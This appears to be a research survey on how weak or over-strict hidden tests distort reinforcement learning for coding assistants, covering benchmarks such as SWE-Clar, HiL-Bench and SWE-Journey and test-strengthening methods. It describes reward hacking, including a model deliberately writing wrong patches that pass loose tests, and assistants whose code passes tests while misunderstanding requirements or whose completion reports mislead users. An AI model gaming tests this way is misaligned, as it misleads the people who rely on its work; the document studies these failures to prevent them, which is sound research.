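Scores were 1.8 points higher overall with the new tests, almost entirely because of medium and hard problems, but the tests may not be the only cause. The team removed problems that the model never solved, separately for each set of tests, so the two runs trained on different selections of problems. Fu and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the code. They write that the runs differed in their tests and sandbox, but also that they couldn't yet try their new sandbox in reinforcement learning. If the sandbox did change, it could account for part of the gain by rejecting correct code less often. In a separate check on 8,234 contest problems, known solutions passed on 7,058 in the new sandbox and 6,851 in the old one.

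The strongest evidence that false positives harm training comes from *Arctic-SWE*. To find repository tasks whose tests were too loose, Liu and colleagues had a language model try to write a wrong patch for each task that would still earn the full reward. It succeeded on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks. One task was to fix a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only graded test of the fix called the function but ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

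The team had a language model strengthen the tests, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks with either the original or the stronger tests. With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by step 200. With the original tests, its best score up to step 350 was 55.5%. A higher training score again did not indicate a better model, since the model trained with the stronger tests had mastered 29.0% of its training tasks by step 250, compared with 40.9% under the original tests.

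This comparison has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues note that most of their comparisons use a single random seed, so luck may explain some of the gap. Their training method also permanently removes a task once all eight rollouts in a group pass. Weak tests may therefore cause training to drop tasks the model can't yet do properly, so part of the harm could come from lost practice rather than from reinforcing wrong code.

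In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested false negatives and false positives in turn, using SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from GitHub projects. Two language models checked whether each test required something that neither the issue nor the repository revealed. The team counted a fault as confirmed only if an agent wrote a reasonable fix that the tests rejected. They found such faults in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%.

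They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on either 512 tasks from the original collection or 512 tasks of matched difficulty that had passed the audit. Over three seeds, training on the audited tasks raised average scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with the original tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had repaired instructions, so most of the gain came from removing and replacing faulty tasks. *The Verification Horizon* also reports that filtering out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests improved scores on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of the benchmark, but not noticeably on SWE-bench Verified.

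Zhang and colleagues next examined false positives in the audited tasks. At least 26.1% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, counting only those shown to have broken something that had worked before. The team turned these demonstrations into new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks and trained the model again. Its training reward on those tasks was about 13 points lower, but its held-out scores changed by only −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

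To see whether the model had learned from the new tests, the team also ran those tests on patches from the earlier training runs, which hadn't used them. The reward for those patches fell by about as much. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 points more often in one comparison and 1.8 points more often in another, so its behavior had barely changed. In the earlier runs, the new tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches on these tasks throughout training. Zhang found the same flat pattern on MBPP, with a much smaller model and easier tasks.

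### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. A positive difference means that better tests or better tasks helped.

| Training tasks | Model | Change | Tasks with the fault | Held-out difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | About 105 extra tests replace 3 | 31% | +0.2 |
| Contest problems | Qwen3-4B | 16 new tests replace 16 old ones | Not reported | +1.8 |
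| SWE-Gym | Qwen3.5-9B | New tests against false positives | 28% (tasks given new tests) | −0.1 and +1.1 |
| SWE-Gym | Qwen3.5-9B | Tasks with false negatives removed or repaired | 28% | +2.4 and +2.7 |
| Repository tasks with loose tests | Qwen3.5-4B | Tests strengthened | 100% | At least +3.6 at step 200 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the largest model gained nothing detectable from the new tests against false positives. But a stronger model's errors may get past a given test suite more often, as the EvalPlus audit suggested. With only three tests per task, the original MBPP suites accepted about 9% of the wrong code from Qwen, a small model. That is close to the 7% for StarCoder, the weak model in the audit. The same tests might catch much less of a stronger model's wrong code, so Zhang's experiment can't rule out greater harm for stronger models.

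The share of tasks with weak tests probably matters more. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks whose tests they had judged too loose, while Zhang flagged 31% of the MBPP tasks and the SWE-Gym team added tests to 28% of theirs. When most tasks have adequate tests, what the model learns from them may carry over to the rest. The arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues are consistent with this, since near-miss rewards did less damage when the error was less frequent.

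False negatives also explain some of the difference. On MBPP, the extra tests introduced about as many errors as they removed, which could have canceled the benefit. This is a common risk when strengthening tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of coding-agent tasks in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference patch.

The SWE-Gym study shows how a false negative can mislead training. One task was to make a data-analysis library warn users about an outdated feature. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the official fix. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. Two used the official sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording. Training therefore reinforced a guess about wording that had nothing to do with solving the problem. About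 a fifth of the groups that the model could learn from came from such tasks.

The audit removed most of the tasks with known false negatives, but the new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches. Tests that caught more of them might have had a larger effect, so the results don't show that false negatives are worse than false positives in general.

The scoring method could also hide a benefit. SWE-bench's tests accept some wrong patches, so a model that learned to write fewer of them might not score higher. Zhang's held-out scoring is stricter but penalizes some correct programs. But lenient scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found a clear difference on SWE-bench Verified.

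Finally, the results conflict less when the losses are measured as a share of the total gain from training. In the contest experiment, training on the existing tests raised the score by 3.2 points and training on the new ones raised it by 5.0, so the improvement was 36% smaller with the existing tests. A loss of about that proportion on MBPP would be roughly 0.75 points, which is Zhang's upper bound. The MBPP experiment rules out a large loss in percentage points, but its total gain was too small to rule out a proportional loss like the one on contest problems.

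### What training might select in a conversation

None of these experiments included a user who could answer questions, so applying their results to a collaborative coding assistant is an inference. Whether the inference holds depends on how a hidden requirement changes the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

The wrong programs on MBPP were varied. When the prompt leaves out a requirement, an untrained assistant is more likely to repeat the same mistake, because it fills the gap with its default guess. For the shop's ratings function, that guess is the plain average. If no test list contains a zero, selection alone would keep rewarding that guess, without the assistant having to discover a trick or learn anything about the tests.

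This could be worse than what Zhang observed. Code based on a default guess is often good apart from the missing requirement, so it would pass a sparse suite more readily than code with a typical bug. If the assistant seldom asks questions, many groups would also contain no correct program, as on the worst MBPP tasks.

Zhang's audit would also undercount such errors, because it did not count programs as incorrect if they failed only where the description left something unspecified. As with the audit by Yao and colleagues, this is fair only when the model cannot ask anyone for clarification.

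On the other hand, some tests that produce false negatives in single-turn training would give useful rewards in collaborative training. One SWE-Gym task required an exact error message that the issue didn't mention, and the untrained model failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added a sentence stating the message, it passed seven out of eight. A collaborative assistant could get the message by asking, and the test would then reward it for asking, provided that the simulated user knows the message and reveals it.

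Before training, developers could adapt Zhang's audit to find tasks whose hidden tests accept a wrong default guess. The untrained assistant would write code for each task without talking to the user. Developers would then run the hidden tests and compare the passing programs with the reference solution on additional inputs.

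## Studies of assistants that must ask for missing requirements

Unlike the training experiments above, several recent benchmarks include a user. Some of them check whether an assistant whose code passes the hidden tests has also found out what the user wanted. Code can pass even when the assistant hasn't found this out, as when the plain average passes because no test list contains a zero.

### Grading the answer and the code separately

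Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, graded an assistant's understanding and its code in separate runs. They built 100 tasks from software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where each client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the original requests and the recorded messages between clients and freelancers, and picked out 512 requirements that mattered for delivery, with three to seven per task. Each requirement comes with a question, a reference answer, and hidden acceptance tests that check the same behavior in the finished software.

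A task begins with an incomplete request and a folder of files. The assistant can inspect the files and question a simulated client for any number of rounds, but it can't start building yet. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, plays the client and sees the complete requirements. The client answers focused questions, but if the assistant asks for the whole specification at once, the client asks which part to discuss first.

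When the assistant decides it has asked enough, two separate runs start from the same conversation. In the coding run, the assistant writes the software without further help from the client, and a task counts as solved only if every acceptance test passes. In the question run, the same model answers questions about the requirements. It can read the files but can't run commands. A judge model, again GPT-5.6 Luna, marks each answer correct, partial or incorrect. The runs are separate because a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund, for example, would give a hint to a model about to write the refund code.

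Simulated users make mistakes, as in the ColBench conversation about the ancestry ratio. SWE-Clar therefore has a separate instance of GPT-5.6 Luna review each of the simulated user's replies before the assistant sees it. The reviewer sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. Revision changed 46.0% of those from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong, a net reduction of about 240 wrong replies.

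### How much asking helps

Li and colleagues tested two models under three conditions. The last column gives the average score for the answers, with half credit for partial answers.

| Model | Condition | Tasks solved | Requirements passed | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No conversation | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Conversation with the client | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
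| GPT-5.6 Luna | All requirements given | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No conversation | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Conversation with the client | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | All requirements given | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

The conversation closed 62% of the gap between no information and full information for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Like ColBench's gain from conversation, this is good evidence that the tests catch many missing requirements.

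Some of the gain probably comes from learning the software's interface rather than subtle requirements like the zeros, since software with the wrong interface will fail almost any test. The client knows how the tests will call the finished software and what form its inputs and outputs must take, and the instructions tell the assistant to ask about these details.

The conversation would also have been worth about as much under a fractional reward, since it raised the share of requirements that Luna's code passed by 45 percentage points and the share of tasks solved by 43. In the earlier calculation for the ratings function, a fractional reward made asking nearly worthless because a single question affected only one test in 20, whereas here a whole conversation settles several requirements, each with its own tests.

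The two models did worse when Li and colleagues let them keep questioning the client while they wrote the code. Luna solved 26% of tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash solved 13% instead of 39%. Their answers about the requirements also got worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have confused old assumptions with new information as the code changed.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of asking for missing details on the 500 repository issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that left out much of the detail, and a simulated user had the full version. Asking raised the share of issues solved by up to 74% relative to working from the summary without asking. With asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The prompt required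 the models to talk to the user, because they rarely asked anything otherwise.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which an agent could have worked out from the repository. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67.2% of the issues where it obtained this information and 60.8% of the others. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13.2% and 4.6%, respectively. Part of the benefit of asking may therefore have come from learning which files to change rather than from learning the requirements.

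Missing information hurts an assistant's performance much more on some tasks and tests than on others. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) cut programming problems down to one sentence each and averaged the results of ten models, all now old. The table shows the share of test cases passed. For the middle column, the models had only the sentence and five rounds of criticizing their own work. For the last column, a simulated user who could see the reference solution commented on the code after each attempt.

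| Problem set | Full description | One sentence, no user | One sentence, comments on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 33.5% | 3.4% | 42.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.9% | 27.4% | 63.1% |
| ClassEval | 71.4% | 48.3% | 75.9% |

On APPS, the one-sentence version was almost useless by itself. On ClassEval, code written from one sentence passed about two thirds as many test cases as code written from the full description, so a reward based on those tests would give much less incentive to find out the rest. Some models may have recognized well-known problems from their training data. The user volunteers the comments, so the results don't measure whether a model asks when it needs to. The comments also included general programming help, which may be why two scores were higher than with the full description.

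### Passing the tests after a wrong answer

SWE-Clar's two runs allow a comparison between what the assistant said about each requirement and what its code did. Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, the code passed a requirement's tests in 86.3% to 91.3% of cases when the answer about that requirement was correct, and in 33.9% to 68.4% when the answer was incorrect.

The top of that second range rests on very few cases. GPT-6 Astra gave only 19 incorrect answers, and its code passed the tests for 13 of those requirements. The lowest rate belongs to GLM-5.3, with 19 passes after 56 incorrect answers. Converting the published percentages back into counts and adding up all nine models gives a steadier picture:

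| Answer about the requirement | Tests pass | Tests fail | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,758 | 318 | 89.7% |
| Partial | 939 | 212 | 81.6% |
| Incorrect | 174 | 207 | 45.7% |

Code that comes with an incorrect answer is about half as likely to pass, so the tests do track understanding to some extent. For training, however, it is more useful to start from the code that passes, because passing earns the reward. Of the 3,871 passes, 174 (4.5%) came with an incorrect answer and 939 (24.3%) with a partial one. The share with an incorrect answer ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.6% for Qwen-3.8 Max.

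These rates are for single requirements. If a reward covered the whole task, a model would lose it by failing any one requirement. The totals also count the same 512 requirements nine times, once for each model, so the counts are not fully independent.

A passed test doesn't show that the assistant learned the requirement by asking. In conversations that ended normally, the client fully explained 249 initially hidden requirements to GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's code passed the tests for 455 requirements. For at least 206 of those, the assistant may have found the requirement in the request or the files, inferred it from an incomplete reply, or guessed.

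Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, the models' later answers about it were incorrect in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and partial in 2.4% to 14.9%. Models can also understand a requirement but implement it incorrectly, as they did in the 318 cases where a correct answer came with failing tests. In one of them, Luna correctly stated that malformed historical data should raise an error, while an empty but valid history should give empty results. But its program first converted every input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so it raised no error.

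Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, found a similar loss with formal specifications, which use a language a computer can check to state exactly what a program must do. A model asked a simulated developer up to ten questions and wrote a clearer description of the task, which a second model then translated into a formal specification. In the best configuration, the share of correct specifications rose from 59.3% to 65.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it did slightly worse than it did without questions.

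### Why the code may pass anyway

The 174 passes with an incorrect answer could be false positives. The code may follow the same misunderstanding as the answer, as with the plain average, and the tests for that requirement may have no case that exposes it.

A lucky default would also produce correct code alongside an answer scored as incorrect. The coding prompt tells the assistant to choose a reasonable implementation where the materials leave a detail open, and that choice is sometimes what the client wanted. In the question run, the model can reply that it doesn't know, but the scoring rules treat a reply with no substantive answer as incorrect. The scoring therefore doesn't distinguish an assistant that admits it doesn't know and picks a sensible default from one that misunderstood the client.

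The code may also be better than the explanation, because a model writing software can run its own checks and may come across cases it wouldn't think of when answering a question. In an example from Li and colleagues, the client wanted a filter that matches no items to return an empty result instead of an error. Luna's partial answer left this out, but its code handled it correctly, and the acceptance tests cover it. The two runs can also differ by chance, and the judge can mark an answer wrongly, although its marks agreed with human judgments on the samples that people reviewed.

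Li and colleagues checked the quality of their tests. For each task, they wrote a second correct implementation that differed from the reference, and the tests accepted it. They also wrote one implementation to violate a single requirement, and the tests for that requirement rejected it.

This check covers 100 of the 512 requirements, with one kind of mistake for each. For the other 412, the evidence that the tests reject wrong code is that they fail on the starter project, which doesn't yet have the required behavior. This is weak evidence. For example, a test of `average_rating` on the list [4, 5, 3] would reject an empty function but still accept the plain average. Even for the 100 requirements, an assistant's misunderstanding may differ from the mistake Li and colleagues chose.

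The check therefore can't show how many of the 174 cases each explanation accounts for. A more direct method would be to have a model write code that follows each incorrect answer exactly, and then run the acceptance tests on that code. If the code passes, the tests have a gap. If it fails, the code that originally passed must have departed from the answer, which points to a lucky default, better reasoning during coding or a grading error. Answers that only express ignorance would have to be left out because they contain nothing to follow. The tasks and tests are public, so other researchers could do this.

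Until someone does, 4.5% is best treated as an upper limit on one kind of false positive, in which the assistant clearly misunderstood a requirement and its code still passed the tests. Other false positives could be among the 939 passes with partial answers. There may also be some among the passes with correct answers, because an assistant can know about a requirement and still break it in a case that no test covers.

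### A benchmark where guessing should fail

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks that an agent could not pass by lucky guesses. They note that in ordinary benchmarks, an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asks. Half of their 300 tasks are changes to software repositories and half are database queries. Each task contains three to five gaps, such as a missing value or contradictory instructions, and many become visible only after the agent has started working. If the agent asks specifically about a missing detail, a tool provides it. Otherwise, the tool returns a message that the question is irrelevant.

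Each missing detail had to be hard for an agent to guess, so reviewers rejected common defaults such as three retries or port 8080. Trinh and colleagues also kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the details.

The 5% limit alone wouldn't rule out guessing. On a task with four independent gaps, an agent that guessed each one correctly 47% of the time would still pass only about 5% of the time. The assurance for any single gap comes from the human reviewers. But the same arithmetic may help in training. When one reward depends on several hidden requirements and tests check all of them, guessing rarely earns the reward, even if each guess is fairly easy.

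The models did badly on HiL-Bench when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had complete information, but 39.3% when it had to ask. On the repository tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result of the ten models tested, at 29%, and asked questions about 53% of the gaps. These scores are much lower than those on SWE-Clar, but the tasks differ in many ways. For example, the assistant in SWE-Clar is instructed to ask about unclear details before it starts coding, while a HiL-Bench agent has to notice the gaps as it works.

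A pass on HiL-Bench is therefore stronger evidence that the agent asked than a pass on most other benchmarks. However, its tasks exclude missing requirements that have a tempting and often correct default. Such requirements are common in real requests, and they are where a guess is most likely to pass a sparse test suite.

### When the user decides that the work is done

People who use coding assistants seldom have hidden tests, so they have to judge the work in other ways. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with four types of user, based on recorded conversations with the coding assistant Claude Code. The benchmark's 30 long tasks contain 594 subtasks in total. Depending on its type, the simulated user marks a subtask as done when the tests pass, when it believes the work is finished, or when the assistant reports that it is.

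Whenever the user considered a stage complete, the benchmark ran that stage's tests for the new features. It also recorded the user's confidence, from 0 to 100, after each turn. The table shows averages over 13 models.

| Simulated user | How the user checks the work | Confidence | Tests passing when the user thinks a stage is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | Doesn't check | 58.9 | 20.2% |
| Product manager | Doesn't check | 60.1 | 26.5% |
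| New developer | Makes a single check | 67.9 | 28.6% |
| Software architect | Tests systematically | 42.3 | 78.1% |

When the non-coder thought a stage was complete, about four in five of its tests were still failing. The architect was the least confident user but got by far the best code. Training on the user's confidence instead of on tests would have given the architect's conversations the lowest average reward.

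The table doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The architect also knows the code, reveals requirements differently and, unlike the non-coder, never starts with a mistaken idea of what to build. Deng and colleagues say their results can't separate these influences. They also gave 11 of the models all the requirements at once, with no user involved, and those models passed 60.3% of the tests for new features by the end. The same models did better with the architect, the most expert user, passing 75.9%, and worse with the other three users, passing between 21.8% and 34.1%.

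The models that asked most did not always do best. Claude Opus 5 asked the user for something in 55.2% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.6%, yet they passed almost the same share of tests when the user thought a stage was done (47.7% and 48.1%). A reward based on those tests would have given Opus 5 no visible advantage for asking about three times as often, though its questions may have had value that the tests don't measure.

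### The missing training experiment

All of these benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show whether rewarding code that passes despite a wrong idea of the requirement makes an assistant ask less. They can only show that such code sometimes occurs. The prompts in SWE-Clar and Ambig-SWE also tell the models to ask, so the results are weak evidence about habits the models may have picked up in training.

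We found no experiment that trains assistants in conversation under both sparse and dense hidden tests and then measures how often they ask for missing requirements. The closest studies are *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains a model with rewards for the quality of its questions, and a similar experiment by Trinh and colleagues with Qwen3-32B on HiL-Bench.

Their reward does not depend on the tests. A question that finds a new gap adds 0.3, while an irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. At the end, the model also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it asked about. On a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model asked better questions and solved more of 30 held-out tasks. Training on database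 tasks also improved the questions asked on repository tasks, and vice versa.

This makes it more plausible that an assistant trained to ask questions on some tasks can learn to ask them on others. But every missing requirement in HiL-Bench counts towards the reward, so the experiment can't show what an assistant learns when the reward covers only some kinds of requirement.

SWE-Clar's tasks would suit an experiment on that question, because each requirement has its own tests. Researchers could train one assistant with all the tests and another without the tests for one kind of requirement, such as how to handle missing values. They would then give both assistants new tasks and count how often each asks about missing values. If the second assistant asked about them less often than the first, but asked about everything else just as often, leaving out those tests would be the likely cause.

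## Ways to make the reward notice a missed requirement

When no test for the ratings function contains a zero, the plain average earns the same reward as the correct function. Developers can improve the tests before training, look for errors in the code the assistant delivers, or reward its questions directly. These methods take very different amounts of work, and each misses some errors.

### Tests built from faulty programs

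The EvalPlus audit found that the most useful extra tests were those that rejected other models' wrong programs. Zhang and colleagues combined their compromise between all-or-nothing and fractional rewards with RobustTests, a system that produces wrong programs on purpose. A language model writes faulty solutions to a programming-contest problem, and the system keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. If several programs pass and fail the same tests, it keeps only one.

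The model then reads these programs in batches and writes inputs that should make at least one of them fail. A validator program discards inputs that break the problem's rules, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system drops any test that all the faulty programs pass. It then groups the remaining tests by which programs they reject and picks some from each group, so that the final suite doesn't check the same thing repeatedly.

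Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with roughly 40 tests each. The table shows its LiveCodeBench scores under an all-or-nothing reward.

| Tests used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing tests | 65.4 |
| Existing tests, picked for variety | 66.9 |
| New tests added, not picked for variety | 66.8 |
| New tests added, picked for variety | 67.8 |

Picking varied tests from the existing pool helped about as much as writing new ones. The full system scored 68.4, compared with 66.2 for the best of four competing methods. About half a point of that difference comes from the compromise reward, which the full system also used.

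Contest problems state their requirements in full, but when a requirement is hidden, the first filter in RobustTests could remove useful faulty programs. If no existing test contains a zero, the plain average passes them all, so the filter would treat it as correct and remove it. The model might still try a zero by luck, but it would no longer have the program that most clearly shows the need for one. Developers could avoid this by comparing candidate programs with the reference on newly generated inputs, as EvalPlus does, instead of relying on the existing tests to identify faulty programs.

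*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) creates tests without needing actual faulty programs. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then writes generator programs that produce many more. Some generators produce random valid inputs. If a problem's answers fall into categories such as yes and no, GPT-4o instead writes a generator for each category, so the tests don't all have the same answer. For the hardest inputs, GPT-4o describes several flawed solutions, works out where each would fail, and writes generators for those cases. Human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and two of them must agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

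The ten directly written inputs are the closest match to ColBench's model-written tests, but they made a poor suite on their own. He and colleagues ran them on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and averaged the results over four levels of difficulty. Only 42.4% of the programs that passed were correct, compared with 79.2% under the full set of tests. The share of correct programs that passed barely changed (92.3% and 91.7%). The results for the directly written inputs varied widely with difficulty, however: 88.3% of the passing programs were correct on the easiest problems and 8.0% on the hardest. ColBench's short functions are probably closer in difficulty to the easiest problems.

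The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, using either the new tests or those from an existing dataset called TACO.

| Training | Solved on one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| New tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

These scores come from only 105 problems, so the single-try gap between the two sets of tests is less than three problems. The TACO tests also rejected more correct code, so fewer false positives may explain only part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues reimplemented this method for their own comparison, with about 40 tests per problem, it scored 65.3, no better than the existing tests.

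Another approach is to train the test writer too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to write both code and tests. A new test earns a positive reward only if it accepts every program that passes a set of trusted tests and rejects at least one program that doesn't. This rule discourages tests that reject correct code, but it carries over any gap in the trusted tests. If no trusted test contains a zero, the plain average counts as correct, and a new test that exposes it can never earn a positive reward. Training would then steer the test writer away from the missing case.

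### Tests written after seeing the code

Writing tests in advance requires anticipating the assistant's mistakes. TestJack, an auditing system built by Yao and colleagues, instead examines finished code and writes tests for the requirements that the code seems to violate. Fully auditing every attempt takes a lot of compute, so the team also built a version that uses less by sharing tests between attempts at the same task.

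The version that uses fewer resources first compares the task's instructions with its existing tests and writes new tests for any requirements left unchecked. It runs these on all the passing attempts, then randomly picks one that still passes and audits it in full. If the audit finds an error, the system runs a test for that error on every other attempt that still passes. It repeats this up to three times per task.

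One task was to add a store for browser cookies to a Python library, and 42 attempts had passed the official tests. The instructions said that the store must work anywhere the library accepts cookies, but the official tests supplied it only when creating a client. Nine attempts failed a new test that supplied the store for a single request. Together, the tests written before any attempt was examined rejected 11 of the 42. Three audits then led to four more tests, which rejected another 13.

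Yao and colleagues compared this version with SWE-ABS, a published method that strengthens tests in advance, without using any attempts. They ran the comparison on the 2,931 passing attempts from three benchmarks, of which the full audit had rejected 1,265.

| Method | Attempts rejected | Share of the full audit's rejections found | Share of its own rejections that the full audit shared |
|---|---|---|---|
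| SWE-ABS | 248 | 9.9% | 50.4% |
| TestJack, tests written in advance only | 345 | 13.4% | 49.3% |
| TestJack, with shared audits | 1,863 | 72.4% | 49.2% |

Most of the difference came from seeing the code. The version with shared audits cost $4,037 in model calls, 15.4% of what the full audit cost. That is still about $32 per task, compared with $0.23 per contest problem in HARDTESTGEN, though contest problems are much smaller.

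The last column of the table, often called precision, measures agreement with TestJack's own full audit, not with the truth. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear instructions. In the full audit, a finding applies only to the attempt under review, while the cheaper version runs the resulting test on every attempt without reviewing each new failure. If the instructions have two reasonable readings and the test enforces one, it rejects every attempt that follows the other. For example, one task required a monitoring tool to count consecutive successful checks and announce a recovery after two. The reference solution reset the counter before announcing the recovery and so reported 0, while all seven audited attempts reported 2. The instructions allowed either. The other two methods also run each test on every attempt, and their precision is about the same.

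Some of the extra rejections may be real errors that the full audit missed. But if the full audit were always right, the cheaper version would make a weak reward. It would accept only about 43% of the good attempts and 28% of the bad ones, for a Youden's J of about 0.16. For SWE-ABS, J would be about 0.03. All of these attempts had already passed the official tests, so J is 0 without any new tests.

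Yao and colleagues audited finished benchmark attempts and didn't train a model. But the sharing method would suit GRPO, which produces a group of attempts at each task. Developers could audit one passing rollout, run any new tests on the rest of the group, and only then assign the rewards. The tests would become stricter as training went on, but developers would still grade every rollout in a group with the same tests.

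For a collaborative coding assistant, the audit would also need access to the simulated user's information, because TestJack's reviewer rejects tests for behavior that the prompt doesn't request.

### Rewarding the questions

Rewarding a model's questions can give it credit for asking about missing ratings even if no test checks them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions about an incomplete software issue before a separate coding agent starts work. Running the coding agent for every set of questions would have made training too expensive, so they rewarded the questions themselves.

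The reward is the average of four scores, each based on the whole set of questions:

- Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the incomplete issue.
- Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions, either in the same set or about other issues.
- Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the full version of the issue.
- Relevance is the average weight of the kinds of information the questions ask for.

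A language model runs these checks in the order above. If a set of questions fails one, it earns no reward and the later checks don't run. This prevents the model being trained from earning credit for answerability by asking for information already in the issue.

The relevance weights come from an earlier experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who removed different kinds of information from 700 versions of software issues and estimated how strongly each kind predicted whether a coding agent's patch passed the tests. Information about the error received the highest weight, 0.340, while expected behavior received 0.105. Because the estimates were uncertain, the researchers describe the ranking only as a trend.

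They tested CLARITI on 250 issues, with the same coding agent in every condition.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue given | 41.6% | Not applicable |

CLARITI solved about as many issues as GPT-5, now an old model, while asking 41% fewer questions. The two differed by three issues out of 250. The share solved fell to 32.0% without the relevance score in training, and to 24.4% without the answerability score. Even with the full version, only about 37% of the questions were answerable, so the coding agent got roughly one useful answer per issue.

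This reward has two weaknesses for an assistant that also writes the code. First, it ignores what happens after the user replies. CLARITI never has to use the answers, because another model writes the code. But a collaborative coding assistant with the same reward could ask whether the list can contain missing ratings, learn that zeros should be skipped, include them in the average anyway, and still get full credit for the question. If the hidden tests contained no zeros, it would also get full credit for the code.

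Separate questions about the requirements, like those in SWE-Clar, would test whether the assistant understood the answer, but not whether its code followed it. Kong and colleagues' reward for informative turns comes closer to testing the second, since it depends on how much the reply changes the assistant's next message. But that change could be a polite acknowledgment or a wrong attempt to handle the zeros.

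The relevance weights are the other weakness, because they depend on which patches passed the tests. If the tests rarely check a kind of requirement, information about it will seem to matter little, and questions about it will earn less reward. A question about missing ratings would probably count as one about expected behavior, which has the second-lowest weight. Developers could reduce this problem by basing the weights on a list of what the user wants rather than on test results.

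### A group of tests for each hidden requirement

With such a list, developers could also check that the tests cover every item. They would write a small group of tests for each hidden requirement, break that requirement in the reference solution, and confirm that the broken version fails at least one of them.

Suppose that the shop has two hidden requirements. The function must skip zeros, and it must return 0 if a product has no ratings at all. To break the first, developers delete the line that skips zeros. To break the second, they make the function return Python's empty value, `None`, when there are no ratings. They then run all three versions on some candidate tests:

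| Test list | Reference | Zeros not skipped | `None` if no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5, 3] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| [4, 0, 5] | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | `None` |

Only [4, 0, 5] exposes the missing line, so it belongs in the group for zeros. The list [0, 0] also contains zeros, but it belongs in the group for products without ratings. Someone who only searched the tests for a zero might have accepted [0, 0] as a check that the function skips zeros. The first list still checks the ordinary average.

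One broken version per requirement isn't always enough. In Python, `ratings.remove(0)` removes only the first zero from a list. Code that calls it once before averaging the ratings passes on [4, 0, 5] but returns 3 instead of 4.5 on [4, 0, 0, 5]. Yao and colleagues found a similar gap in a real task, where the code had to move readers' notes between book records and count the notes it couldn't move. The official test had one such note, so an attempt that always reported one failure passed. A test with two conflicting notes caught it.

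Grouping the tests also increases the gain from asking. In the earlier calculation, where the reward was the fraction of tests passed and one list in 20 contained a zero, asking about the zeros raised the average reward by only 0.03, before subtracting the 0.05 penalty for a question. If the reward is the share of groups passed, and there are three groups including the ordinary average, the gain rises to 0.8 × 0.7 / 3, or about 0.19. If the code must pass every group to earn anything, the gain is 0.56. Both are well above the penalty. These figures assume, as before, that code with an unrelated bug earns nothing and that the user answers the question.

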